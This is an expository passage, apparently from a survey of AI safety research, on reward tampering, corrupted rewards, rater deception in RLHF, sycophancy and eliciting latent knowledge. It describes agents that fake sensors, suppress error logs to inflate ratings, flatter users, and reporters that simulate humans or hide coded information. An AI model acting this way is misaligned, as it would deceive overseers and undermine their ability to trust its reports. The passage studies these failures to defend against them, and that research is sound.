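Reward function tampering has a fairly simple remedy. Everitt and colleagues credit it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed *Gödel machines*, theoretical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. In *current-reward-function optimization*, the agent imagines where each plan would lead and scores the result with the reward function it has now. A standard agent at step k maximises the first of these sums, and the modified agent maximises the second:

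Σ R(Sᵢ; Θᵢ), where Θᵢ is the reward function in place at each future step i

Σ R(Sᵢ; Θₖ), where Θₖ is the reward function in place now

A plan to flip the numbers on the grid raises the first sum but not the second, because the second does not use the flipped numbers. The agent also cannot change the present function, which is already fixed when it chooses its action.

The agent may still have an incentive to influence its future reward function, since that function will guide its later actions. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that takes this into account *TI-considering* (TI for time-inconsistency). Such an agent has an incentive to preserve its current reward function, which protects a good function from accidental changes. On the grid, however, it avoids both the user and the tiles that flip the numbers, and goes on collecting rocks, which is the wrong task. A *TI-ignoring* agent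 plans as if its current function would guide all its later actions, so it has no incentive to avoid the user or change the numbers. This lets people repair a bad reward function, and on the grid the agent collects diamonds after the user corrects it.

The results for both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends only on the state. Everitt and colleagues give an example that breaks the first assumption, in which an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The result for the TI-considering agent also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop.

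Current-reward-function optimization does not solve the problem of fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues include an algorithm for a TI-ignoring agent whose rewards depend on observations. The agent predicts its future observations and scores them with its present reward function. If a plan leads to a view full of fake diamonds, that function counts them and gives the plan a high score. An invented comparison of three plans shows the difference. The rule in every column is to count the diamonds in the goal area, except where the agent rewrites it.

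| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Present rule applied to predicted observations | Present rule applied to predicted states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one real diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite the rule so that it always returns 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tape four fake diamonds to the lens | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A standard agent uses the first column of scores and rewrites the rule. An agent that applies its present rule to predicted observations has no reason to rewrite it, but prefers four fake diamonds to one real one. An agent that applies the same rule to predicted states pushes the real diamond. The last two agents have the same rule and planning skill and differ only in the rule's input, so the motive to fake the view comes from defining the objective on observations. Ring and Orseau had already noted in a footnote that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box.

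It is hard to extend the remedy by judging every plan with the present camera as well as the present reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can run a reward function on any string of bits, whereas the observation function takes a state of the world. To work out what today's untouched camera would show after a plan, the agent would first have to predict that state, which a model that predicts only images can't do. A photograph in front of the lens would also still fool the untouched camera. The agent would need a model that represents the diamond separately from pictures of it.

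To remedy input tampering, Everitt and colleagues change the reward function's input to either the agent's whole history or its belief state. They also mention isolating or encrypting the reward process, but don't expect such defences to hold indefinitely against more capable agents. Their analysis concerns the incentive to tamper, and an agent without that incentive could still do harm if its reward function described the wrong task.

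### The cost of going blind

An agent that falsifies its own sensors may lose information it needs. For simplicity, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent and the reward function receive the same observation. In their diagram, an observation affects reward both directly and by informing the agent's next action, which affects later rewards. The second effect gives the agent some reason to keep its observations accurate. If the reward function has its own sensor, the agent can falsify that sensor without losing information, so its overall incentive to tamper is stronger.

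How much this restrains an agent depends partly on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the household robot earns a reward of 0.8 per step for honest work and 1 per step with a faked thermometer. But without real readings, it has a 1% chance at each step of overloading a circuit and cutting off its own power, after which it earns nothing. On average, faking earns more than honest work over 10 steps (about 9.6 versus 8) but less over 100 steps (about 63 versus 80). The two are about equal at 47 steps.

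The restraint also depends on whether the agent can falsify the rewarded part of an observation without falsifying the rest. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only the reward number and still receives everything else. They compare this to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to learn about the world. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they stop receiving information about the world. This creates a conflict when the environment can also overwrite their code, because they need that information to survive.

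An agent that can turn the fake diamonds on and off loses less by using them. On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, trying to add a fifth fake diamond removes all of them and clears the view. The agent could therefore look around, memorise the layout, and then cover its lens. Having the agent and the reward function share sensors is a useful precaution, but it becomes less effective as the agent's memory and world model improve.

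### An agent that aims at the true reward

If the fault lies in defining the objective on the signal, an obvious response is to have the agent maximise the true reward and treat the signal only as evidence about it. The 2017 paper on corrupted rewards tests this idea. In it, Everitt and colleagues define a *corrupt-reward Markov decision process*, which has six parts:

⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩

S, A and R are finite sets of states, actions and possible rewards, with rewards between 0 and 1. T is the transition rule, Ṙ gives the true reward in each state, and C is the corruption function. In state s the agent receives the observed reward R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), which equals the true reward where the sensor works and is always 1 where the sensor is stuck at its maximum. The agent can see which state it is in, so the hidden variable is the true reward.

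The model covers more than tampering. In one of its examples, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. The 2021 paper would class this as gaming the reward function, because the agent earned its points without interfering with the scoring.

In symbols, the impossibility result described earlier, which holds for every policy π, is

Reg(M, π) ≥ ½ × max Reg(M, π̌).

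M is the set of possible worlds, Reg is the worst-case regret over those worlds, and the maximum is over all policies π̌. The factor of one half comes from the mirrored worlds described earlier, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r. Over t steps, a policy's true rewards in a world and its mirror image add up to t. If the best policy in some world earns t and the worst earns nothing, no policy can guarantee a regret below t/2.

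Everitt and colleagues get a milder result under two sets of assumptions. The first is the limit on corruption mentioned earlier, which allows at most q corrupt states among the "risky" ones, those that designers can't guarantee are uncorrupted. The second is that the environment is easy, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state, and that high rewards are common. For example, at least half of the risky states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

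Two natural agents can still do badly under these assumptions. One maximises expected observed reward, and the other maximises expected true reward, using the observed reward as evidence. Everitt and colleagues prove that some sets of worlds meet all the assumptions but leave both agents with a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

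The second agent's failure is more surprising. In the proof, the agent visits every state and then settles in the one that looks best on its evidence. But another possible world would have produced exactly the same observations, and in that world the agent's chosen state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while the state that looked worst has the highest. Only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen. The agent never learns of its mistake because it receives information about a state's reward only while it is in that state, and the reward it observes in the corrupt state stays high.

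This agent fails because it can't tell which evidence to trust, even though its target is already defined on a hidden variable and it isn't trying to inflate its signal. Defining the target over hidden states removes a motive for tampering, but the agent also needs a way to check its evidence. One remedy in the 2017 paper is to give the agent feedback about states other than its current one.

Another approach is to optimise less hard. A *quantilising* agent finds all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. Under the same assumptions, and with the best threshold, its long-run regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))², where |S| is the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt (q/|S| = 0.001), the bound is about 0.06. The guarantee weakens quickly when corrupt states are common or good ones are rare.

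Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with several goal tiles that gave a reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile that gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.0092. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged an observed reward of 0.915 and a true reward of 0.765, although its true reward varied widely between runs. A comparison based only on observed reward would have ranked Q-learning slightly higher.

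## Human approval as a measurement

A thermometer reading depends on the air around the bulb. A rating depends on what the rater believes, and that belief depends on what the rater saw:

what happened → what the rater saw → what the rater believes → rating

Human approval is one more signal, and the rater is part of the measuring instrument. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters believed it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback.

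A better camera angle would have helped there, but Lang and Forré point out that raters can also lack the ability to judge what they see. Someone can read every line of a long proof and still not know whether it is correct. People may also be unable to put a number on how much they value an outcome.

Ratings are noisy as well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found that identical content received ratings across the whole scale. Averaging many ratings tends to remove random scatter but not the effect of a false belief that most raters share, so a system can earn higher ratings by encouraging that belief.

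### What training on comparisons maximises

The 2024 paper by Lang and colleagues works out what this does to training. Let s be the full sequence of states in one episode and G(s) its true return, the sum of its rewards. The rater sees only a sequence of observations o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o), which is a probability for each sequence of states that might lie behind it. Shown two logs, the rater prefers o to o′ with probability

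σ(β × (E_B[G | o] − E_B[G | o′])).

E_B[G | o] is the return the rater expects, given what they saw. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably the rater picks the log that looks better to them.

The standard algorithm treats these choices as if the rater had compared the states themselves. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and observations that contain no randomness, it learns the following function, up to a constant:

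G_obs(s) = E_B[G | O(s)].

G_obs is how good the episode looks to the rater. Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, which the paper calls J_obs, even if another policy has a higher average true return, J.

The rater *overestimates* an episode by G_obs(s) − G(s) when this is positive, and *underestimates* it by G(s) − G_obs(s) when that is positive. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

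- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher J_obs than the reference policy, and the rater overestimates it more on average.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower J than the reference policy, and the rater underestimates it less on average.

Neither definition mentions intentions, so a system with no concept of a rater can meet both. By the paper's main theorem, if training favors a policy that is worse than the truly best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the best policy. This is because, for any policy, J_obs equals J plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If a policy has a lower J than the best policy but a higher J_obs, its average overestimate must be larger or its average underestimate smaller.

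In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation is worth 10, and a failed one is worth −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way is worth −6. After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. The table applies the paper's formulas to two of the settings in its experiments.

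| After installing the drivers, the agent… | True value | Value to the rater | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *CUDA succeeds 50% of the time; rater's suspicion 50%* | | *CUDA succeeds 10% of the time; rater's suspicion 90%* | |
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

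"Suspicion" is the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log shows the drivers but nothing about CUDA. In the first setting, the best policy is to try CUDA with normal logging, but suppressing errors looks better to the rater, so training selects the policy that suppresses them, which is called deceptive inflation. The rater would have to be more than five-sixths sure of a hidden failure to remove the incentive to suppress errors.

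In the second setting, the CUDA installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop without trying it. But a very suspicious rater reads the resulting log as a cover-up, so training selects a policy that attempts the installation and probably fails visibly. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Making raters more suspicious is therefore not a general remedy. If CUDA has some chance of success, but less than one in three, standard training fails to select the best policy at every level of suspicion.

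### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

A learning algorithm could do better if it knew B, because it could then treat each choice as evidence about what the rater thought had happened. Suppose a function G′ averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation. Adding G′ to the true return would not change the rater's choices, so no amount of feedback could reveal the difference. Lang and colleagues show that the algorithm can recover the true return, up to a constant, if and only if zero is the only such G′ among the returns that a reward on states could produce. In the paper's notation, this condition is ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

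The CUDA example does not meet the condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of these two outcomes. If the rater considers them equally likely, values of 10 and 10 fit the feedback, but so do 110 for success with errors suppressed and −90 for success with normal logging. An agent trained on the second pair would suppress errors even though the algorithm modeled the rater's beliefs correctly. In a similar example about installing the Python package NumPy, the condition holds and the feedback determines the objective.

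Lang and colleagues tested four such settings with a simulated rater. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three settings. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the objective ambiguous. They also proved that without this ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return.

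The larger difficulty is writing B down, since nobody forms a probability for every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré's 2025 paper replaces these probabilities with beliefs about *features*, such as whether a program has a security vulnerability. A person values each feature ω by some amount R_ω. An episode's true return and its rating are then

G = Σ λ_ω R_ω and rating = Σ ε_ω R_ω,

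where λ_ω is how strongly the feature is present and ε_ω is how strongly the rater believes it is present. The algorithm works out the values R_ω from ratings and beliefs, and then applies them to the true features.

In one of their examples, a rater judges four programs. One has a vulnerability that the rater misses, so the rater believes that none of them has one. The ratings therefore don't show how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities, and an algorithm could even infer that they are desirable. Adding a fifth program with a vulnerability that the rater spots solves the problem, even though the rater still misses the first one. Suppose (with invented ratings) that the rater gives 2 to the program whose vulnerability they missed and −7 to the fifth program, which they think differs only in having a vulnerability. A vulnerability then lowers the rating by 9, so an algorithm that knows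 about the missed one can correct that program's rating from 2 to −7.

Raters can therefore make mistakes, as long as the algorithm knows what they believed and they sometimes notice each kind of problem. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the ratings determine the true return. They also show that designers can use a model without the rater's exact list of features if it is complete and *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the true model allows.

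Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations. One copy of the AI model would process the full episode. A second copy, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, would process what the rater saw. Designers could also use an earlier, less capable version of the AI model instead of the prompted copy. A simple function would be fitted to predict the ratings from the second copy's representations, then applied to the first copy's representations to score episodes. They have not tested the proposal, and they call getting the second copy to reproduce the rater's blind spots its most speculative part. Any correction of this kind also needs λ_ω, an account of what really happened that does not come from the rater, so the corrected objective is a function of hidden features, consistent with the argument about signals.

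### Ranking pictures and ranking actions

A system can hide things from raters without planning to mislead them. In John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an AI tries to learn what a person wants by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The person would much prefer a world without it, but the pictures don't show it, so they rank the two worlds about equally. They rank a world low when its pictures show mass graves, most likely from news broadcasts.

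The AI may conclude that the person wants atrocities kept out of the news. This fits the rankings better than the conclusion that the person wants no atrocities, because the worlds with unreported atrocities ranked well. More pictures of the same kind would strengthen the wrong conclusion.

An obvious response is to have the AI describe the actions it could take and let the person rank those. This resembles the remedy for reward function tampering, in which an agent judges its plans by its present reward function before carrying them out. Wentworth argues that it would work for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and an accurate model of the world, who also knew where each action fitted into that model. Real people fall short in three ways:

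- They cannot work out all the effects of an action.
- Their model of the world may predict the wrong effects even if they have time to work them out.
- The action may involve something their model has no place for, as genetic engineering would have for people in premodern times.

Someone who approves an arms sale because they don't foresee the massacre it will make possible makes much the same mistake as someone who overlooks the massacre in the pictures. Both judgments depend on the person's estimate of how good the outcome is, which can be wrong because the pictures leave something out or because the person fails to predict what the described action will cause. Approval of single actions has other uses in safety proposals, but it does not give the AI access to the outcome itself. Wentworth's pointers problem is the broader problem of how to specify what in the world the variables in a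 person's model correspond to.

### Flattery and its origins

*Approval-seeking* is doing what a rater will judge good, whether or not it is good. Its most studied form in language models is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a small bias in ratings can grow during training. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(cr), where r is the answer's learned reward and c is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

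Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 30% of its answers, and agreeing answers earn one point more than answers that correct the user. The share that agree rises to 54% at optimization strength c = 1 and to 90% at c = 3. From a starting share of 1%, it rises to about 3% and 17%. Optimization amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create one. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

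Human ratings tend to favour agreement, but studies differ on how strongly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in that data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found a more limited effect. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree depended on the subject, whether the user's claim was valid and how the dataset's makers had collected the ratings.

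*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that training on preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. The researchers studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Models first learn to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to produce answers like those that raters preferred. The researchers tested whether each copy abandoned correct answers when a user objected, whether it echoed a user's opinions, and whether it flattered people who asked for advice.

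Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sycophancy scores just before preference training were already at least 92% of the scores after it. One model's tendency to echo opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later stage that rewarded answers that could be checked automatically. A flattering answer is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from ratings to seek approval, since it may have learned to flatter by imitating its training examples. The study is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which the effect of preference training depends on how the reward treats agreement and on how the model behaved beforehand. It also means that better ratings alone may not remove sycophancy.

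### Approval without correctness

Other experiments measured approval and quality separately. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared language models before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating of 5, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the models also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

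The most detailed study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), is older and used smaller models. Its tasks had known answers, so the researchers could compare raters' judgments with the truth. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, hired online, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run it and write their own tests.

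For the reading task, the researchers trained models on two rewards. The general reward imitated the preferences of people comparing chatbots online, and the task-specific reward imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments about passages. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. They then compared each model before and after this training.

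| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than chance after training. They worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes for the reading task before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

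The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and raters found their invented evidence more convincing. Their programs were harder to read, so raters had to rely on tests. One of their wrong programs passed all of a rater's own tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often, so the damage came from the imperfect reward and not from reinforcement learning in general. The study was limited to models with about 7 billion parameters and to raters' verdicts of right or wrong, and its programming reward was an automatic stand-in for human judgement. The results show that training can raise approval without raising correctness, but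 they don't show whether the models aimed to mislead people.

### Informing, slowing down and assisting raters

These raters were rushed and alone. Developers could give raters more information, time and help, and each can make a real difference. In the CUDA example, a complete log would remove the incentive to suppress errors. Extra time works when all the evidence is available and people can understand it. The correct answers that Wen and colleagues used for the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

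But careful ratings do not guarantee a reward that is safe to optimise. The task-specific reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment imitated judgements by people who had also worked without a time limit. After the system was trained on that reward, raters given three minutes still accepted many more wrong answers than before. The reward model may have learned the judgements imperfectly, and slow, careful raters might have caught the errors in the trained system's answers. If so, developers would need such raters to check the system's outputs as well as to supply its training data.

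Giving raters an assistant adds another source of evidence that can be wrong. Lang and Forré cite work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would have missed. Amplification and debate develop this idea. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) shows why the assistant's own aim matters. People took a quiz while a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a financial incentive, argued for right or wrong answers. Human persuaders who argued for wrong answers lowered accuracy to 62.4%, 7.8 points below that of people who took the quiz alone. Claude raised accuracy more than the humans did when it argued for right answers, and lowered it more when it argued for wrong ones. An assistant rewarded for convincing the rater has the same incentive problem as the system it is helping to judge.

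Lang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the problem disappears. If raters knew the agent's exact policy and how the environment worked, and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J even if they observed nothing, because they could work out how often the agent suppressed errors and how often CUDA failed. Real raters need another way to find out, and Lang and colleagues suggest letting them question the system about what happened. This helps only if the system reports what it has inferred. A *human simulator*, which answers as a person would after seeing the same log, would repeat the rater's mistake.

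## The human simulator

Designers could also ask the system what is happening. A system that accurately predicts what a camera will show after a complicated plan is carried out probably also computes how the plan affects the room and the camera. If people could get that information, they would not have to detect every trick themselves.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this remedy in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. Eliciting latent knowledge, often shortened to ELK, is the problem of training a system to report what it has inferred about things people cannot see.

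### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot operate it, so an AI does. The AI's main component is a *predictor*, which takes recent camera footage and a possible series of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge whether predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video gets the best score from that model.

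A powerful search may select actions that nobody can understand. These might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still show a diamond. Like Taylor et al., Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on extra sensors, which would also put the owner in an arms race with their own security system.

To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor must represent the theft or the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that draws on the same calculations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. They consider only questions like this one, whose answer would be obvious to anyone who knew what had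 happened.

Designers can train the reporter only on cases that people can check. For instance, they could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious on video. They would then hope the reporter stays accurate when a stronger AI tampers without leaving a visible trace.

### Two networks and two ways to answer

To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the first. *Inference* means fixing the variables one has observed and calculating the probabilities of the rest. Real systems are messier, but a predictor could work this way, and Christiano and colleagues want a training method that succeeds however the predictor works.

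The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A reporter could fill in the human's variables in either of two ways:

- A *direct translator* searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the human's location variable to match.
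- A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

The table shows how each would answer the question of whether the diamond is still in the vault.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | No | No | Yes |
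| A robber takes it behind a crooked photograph | No | No | Yes |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect fake image | No | Yes | No |

Write z for the predictor's internal state, t(z) for its translation into human terms, v for the video and actions, and h(v) for what a person concludes from them. People produce the training labels, so each label is h(v). If the designers keep only the cases that people and the predictor both get right, then t(z) = h(v) in every one. For any loss function ℓ, which penalises wrong answers, the total over the training set is the same for both reporters:

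Σ ℓ(t(z), h(v)) = Σ ℓ(h(v), h(v)).

Unlike a rule based only on the thermometer reading, the reporter has the information it needs, because z differs between a real diamond and a faked one. But the designers score it using only its answer and a label that people derived from v, and those people lack that information. If training yields a human simulator, the search again favours plans that would fool a person.

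### Mistakes in the labels

The two reporters score equally well only if the labels contain no mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a convincing fake fools the labellers in 20 of 10,000 training cases. A perfect human simulator would match all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator would be marked wrong on 20. With a million cases of the same kind, the translator would be marked wrong on 2,000. The scarf labelled as a strawberry was a small-scale version of this problem. Christiano and colleagues cite that Yudkowsky essay and note that some writers regard such errors as the main obstacle to learning the direct translator.

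They are more hopeful that label errors can be handled. If a training method favoured the translator when labels were perfect, it would tolerate some errors. For example, a method that needed only 10,000 examples to learn the translator could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Designers could also penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better, and could train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. If the person was still unsure, they would give no label.

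This optimism has some experimental support. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, and the strongest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. The researchers called this surprising and doubted it would hold for superhuman models, which they expected to be very good at imitating human supervisors.

### Giving the labellers more evidence

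Christiano and colleagues test each proposed fix through a game in which a builder suggests a training method and a breaker describes a situation where it would fail. One coherent counterexample, even an unlikely one, is enough to defeat a proposal. The results therefore show what could go wrong, but not how often it would.

One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the video shows. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the case. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could discover. The operator exploits one of them, while a watcher thinks of three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the watcher gives wrong answers in training, so the direct translator does better.

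The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough human who checks all one hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well as the translator on every case a human operator can devise. It still fails when the vault's AI uses a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers another way to inform the labellers. Designers install a second set of sensors, such as extra cameras and seismographs, and never train the predictor on their readings. The labellers see these readings before they give labels, so they catch some tampering that the main camera misses.

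The human simulator can improve here too, by predicting the readings of all the sensors, including those held out, and answering as a person would after seeing them all. This may take little more computation than before. The AI might notice the extra sensors or guess their location from the designers' past choices, and it can predict what a sensor would show without being certain that the sensor exists.

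Designers could instead train a model to predict the reading of any sensor they describe, including ones they never build. But every training example would involve a sensor that existed. Given a description of a sensor that doesn't exist, the model might predict what a dataset would contain if somebody had typed in a false description. Some tampering might also be invisible to every sensor. In the Center's extreme example, tiny machines replace the objects in a room and reproduce the result of any experiment. If someone breaks a fake egg, the machines make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk.

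People could also run experiments after the fact, with another AI suggesting what to try. That AI might suggest actions that fake evidence of a problem, so people would have to distinguish real cover-ups from faked ones. They might assume that exposing a real cover-up takes fewer steps than faking one, but the Center describes a case where this fails. Suppose that exposing a cover-up takes N steps if the AI spent 10N + 100 steps on it. A cover-up of 200 steps takes 10 steps to expose, but one of 2,100 steps takes 200. Someone could fake evidence of a problem in an untouched room in 110 steps, so the thoroughly falsified room would look safer than the untouched one.

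### Rewarding answers that vary

Another group of proposals keeps the labels unchanged and looks for a difference in how the two reporters behave. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000.

When a safe diamond and a stolen one produce identical video, the human simulator has to give the same answer for both, but the direct translator gives different answers. Several entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or vary more with the predictor's internal state.

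A human simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who saw the video would be 90% sure that the diamond was safe. The simulator turns the internal state into an arbitrary number from 1 to 10, and reports a theft whenever the number is 10. Its answers vary with the internal state but don't indicate whether a theft took place. It makes no extra mistakes in the training cases, where people are sure of the answer.

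Random answers are not much use, so other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter could then encode information for the second AI in its choice of words. Even if designers restricted the wording and checked that answers were consistent with one another, the reporter could encode information in its answers to questions that the evidence does not settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The evidence often does not settle whether anyone has tampered with the camera either. The Center still gave prizes to proposals that only this last counterexample defeated, because the counterexample works only if the code is easy to compute.

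A prize also went to a proposal to penalise abrupt changes in answers. Suppose a robber makes ten attempts, putting up a fake screen a little faster each time, until on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives similar answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its description of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its internal state only slightly but can greatly change what that state describes.

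### Truthful answers and honest answers

Each counterexample rules out one proposal, but Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove more general results about training on feedback. They distinguish the true model of the environment, M*, from the agent's model, Mᴬ. Suppose the agent receives observations o and a question about a variable Y.

- The answer y is *truthful* if Y = y in fact.
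- The answer y is *honest* if no other value is more probable according to the agent: Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o) for every ŷ, with both probabilities calculated in Mᴬ.

Their example is a football referee who has to decide whether a player was offside. The referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, so when they make a rare mistake, the referee's call is honest but not truthful. A second referee has linesmen who are always right but believes they took bribes, and so makes wrong calls that are also honest. The first referee lacks the necessary information, while the second has it but relies on a bad model.

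Theorem 4.1 covers the case where the agent's observations always determine the value of Y, so that one value has probability 1 in M*. In suitable environments, the best guess of an agent above some level of capability is then always correct, and its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The proof uses an earlier result that an agent which does nearly as well as possible under every change to its environment must have a nearly accurate causal model of it. Once the model's error is below one half, it gives the true value a probability above one half, so no other value can be more likely.

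Developers usually can't read an agent's beliefs, but they can reward true answers to questions they can check. An agent does best under this reward by giving the answer it considers most likely, even if that answer is sometimes wrong. So within training, rewarding truth encourages honesty. The remaining problem is how the agent answers questions the developers can't check.

### Two goals that training cannot separate

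Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that judges whether computer code is correct. It learns from snippets that a human engineer has labelled. Its developers then want it to judge adversarial code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. Even if every training label is right, the agent might learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it.

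This is called *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let S be the set of distributions that the developers can use for training. The training environment is ambiguous between two objectives U and Ũ if, for every distribution in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. An agent is *robustly capable* on S if its policy is optimal for every distribution in S.

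Lemma 1 says that if a training method may output any robustly capable agent, and its environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, then it may output an agent that pursues Ũ on new distributions. The proof is short:

1. Take an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every distribution, inside and outside S.
2. Within S, policies that are optimal for Ũ are also optimal for U, so the agent is robustly capable by the developers' own standard.
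3. The training method may therefore output it.
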